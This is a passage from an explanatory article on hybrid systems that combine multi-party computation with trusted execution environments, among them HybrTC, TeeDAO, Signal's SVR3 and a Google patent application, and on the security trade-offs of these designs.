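5. Bank A sends B a Bloom filter, a compact summary of A's department codes. B drops the row for Roads, which isn't in the summary, and sends A the row for Health.
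6. Bank A looks up the code in its own table and adds the two encrypted amounts without learning the 12.
7. The government decrypts the result, 42 million for Health.

To hide how many departments matched, B's enclave first divides its rows at random into as many parts as there are banks. The banks then run the join once for each part, so each bank sees only the size of a partial result. The enclaves also sign what they receive and produce, and the government checks that the output of one step is the input of the next, which catches a bank that swaps its table between steps.

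A query that selected a quarter of about a million records took 166 seconds with two servers. Wu and colleagues report that this is more than 18,752 times faster than cryptographic solutions, which would take about 36 days by that ratio.

The figure reflects the system HybrTC was compared with more than MPC in general. The comparisons include Senate, which runs database queries in garbled circuits and withstands malicious parties. The gap was much smaller between HybrTC's join alone and three specialised protocols for finding common records. For 1,024 records, HybrTC took 82 milliseconds and the others took 90 to 527, and two of the three sent less data. ORQ, the more recent MPC system described earlier, also avoids most of the work that made joins so slow, so a comparison with it would probably be closer.

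Wu and colleagues say that the banks distrust each other's enclaves, but they still depend on those enclaves to protect the scrambling key. If bank A extracted this key from its own enclave, it could compute the code for every department name and recognise the ones that bank B sent. Department names are hardly secret, but Wu and colleagues also describe hospitals that join their records by patient ID. A hospital with the key could try every possible ID and find out which belong to the other hospital's patients. The encrypted amounts would stay secret, because only the client can decrypt them. HybrTC assumes that the client is honest and does not collude with any server.

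### Shares in several enclaves

In the designs so far, at least one enclave holds sensitive information, even if only a key. If each enclave holds only a secret share, an attacker must compromise several to recover the data.

Jie and others used this approach for graph neural networks, which learn from connected items such as people and their contacts. According to Liu and colleagues, users split their data into two shares and send one to an SGX enclave on each of two servers. The enclaves compute on the shares, so a side-channel attack on one server reveals only random numbers. Attestation shows that each server runs the agreed program, which is meant to stop a malicious server from poisoning the model with false results.

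The scheme protects the data well if a different organisation owns each server. Even if both owners broke into their own enclaves, each would have only one share, and they would have to collude to reconstruct the data, as in ordinary MPC. But both servers use SGX, so an outsider who used a flaw in it to break into both could reconstruct the data.

Using different kinds of TEE reduces that risk. Otak combined TEEs from three manufacturers at each server to generate keys, and *TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to services that keep secrets for years. Its prototype runs on Intel SGX, Intel TDX and CSV, a TEE from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon. It stores data as Shamir shares and computes on them with an MPC protocol inside the enclaves. The protocol tolerates *t* malicious members out of 3*t* + 1, and any *t* + 1 shares are enough to rebuild the secret.

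Time is on the attacker's side in such a service. Someone might break into one enclave this year and another the next, and end up with enough shares. TeeDAO therefore refreshes the shares regularly. In the first example of secret sharing, the shares of 16 were 71 and 45. To refresh them, the servers add two new random numbers that sum to zero modulo 100, say 30 and 70. The shares become 1 and 15, which still add up to 16. A thief who stole the 71 last year and steals the 15 today gets 86, which means nothing. (TeeDAO does the equivalent with Shamir's polynomials.)

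The members also decide together who belongs to the group, so no single administrator can add or remove them. They check each other's attestation reports against the makers' lists of vulnerable versions. If a member's version is listed, the others vote to remove that member and create new shares without it. A patched machine can rejoin with a new share.

Xu and colleagues report that TeeDAO adds less than 10% to the running time of most computations and up to 18% for machine learning, compared with ordinary MPC that protects against malicious parties. TeeDAO makes MPC harder to break into, but unlike most of the hybrids described earlier, it doesn't make it faster.

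### Do enclaves from one maker count as separate parties?

MPC depends on parties that won't fail together. Liu and colleagues call it debatable whether enclaves on different machines meet this condition when the same manufacturer certifies them all, as when several SGX machines rely on Intel's attestation service. A manufacturer that lost its root secrets, or had to hand them over to a government, could expose every enclave at once. Using more manufacturers would help, but the parties would then have to decide which ones to trust. Strict criteria may leave only a few, such as Intel and AMD, while lenient criteria may let in a TEE that is already compromised.

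How much this matters depends on who runs the machines. If Munich and Rome each run their own server, the data stays protected even after every enclave has failed, as long as they keep their promise not to pool their shares. If they rent both servers from the same cloud company, only the enclaves keep the shares apart, and a single flaw in them could expose the data.

TeeDAO answers the objection by assuming that flaws in different TEE implementations are unrelated. Its prototype shows how hard this is to achieve. With four servers, *t* is 1 and two shares rebuild the secret. There are only three kinds of TEE, so at least two servers share a kind, and a flaw in that kind could reveal everything. Larger groups have the same problem, because dividing 3*t* + 1 servers among three kinds always leaves at least *t* + 1 of one kind. Xu and colleagues count different versions of the same hardware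 as different implementations, which helps if a flaw affects only one version.

Two of the three kinds, SGX and TDX, also share Intel's attestation system, so someone with a stolen key could forge reports for both. A group using enclaves from four or more independent makers would avoid this, but it might not find that many.

Removing compromised members also has a weakness, because it depends on the makers' lists. AMD and Intel don't count interposer attacks as vulnerabilities, so a machine whose owner has broken into it this way might never be listed, and the owner could read its new share after every refresh. TeeDAO tolerates this in up to *t* members at once.

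### Services that use both

The messaging app Signal combines secret sharing with TEEs in its deployed key recovery system, SVR3. According to Xu and colleagues, SVR3 splits each user's secret into shares and stores them in SGX, AMD SEV and Amazon's Nitro enclaves at different cloud companies. Compromising one kind of TEE, or one company, isn't enough to recover the secret. SVR3 stores small secrets and doesn't analyse data, so it avoids the slow part of MPC.

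The data analysis and AI services described earlier each rely on one of the two technologies. For example, the Munich and Rome study uses MPC, and Meta's Private Processing uses TEEs.

*Secure Computation Using Multi-Party Computation and a Trusted Execution Environment* (Wang and Yung, 2026), a Google patent application, describes a group of MPC servers with a separate enclave. A user's device splits a request into shares, which the servers use to select data items that remain in shares. The servers check the enclave's program and send it the items' shares. The enclave rebuilds the readable items, sorts them or computes dot products, and returns the results as new shares. The servers then finish the computation under MPC.

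Google's system resembles STAMP, which also gives an enclave the operations that are slow in MPC. Someone who could read everything inside Google's enclave would see every item it sorts, but not the data that stay with the MPC servers. The application dates from April 2022, and Google may never have built the system.
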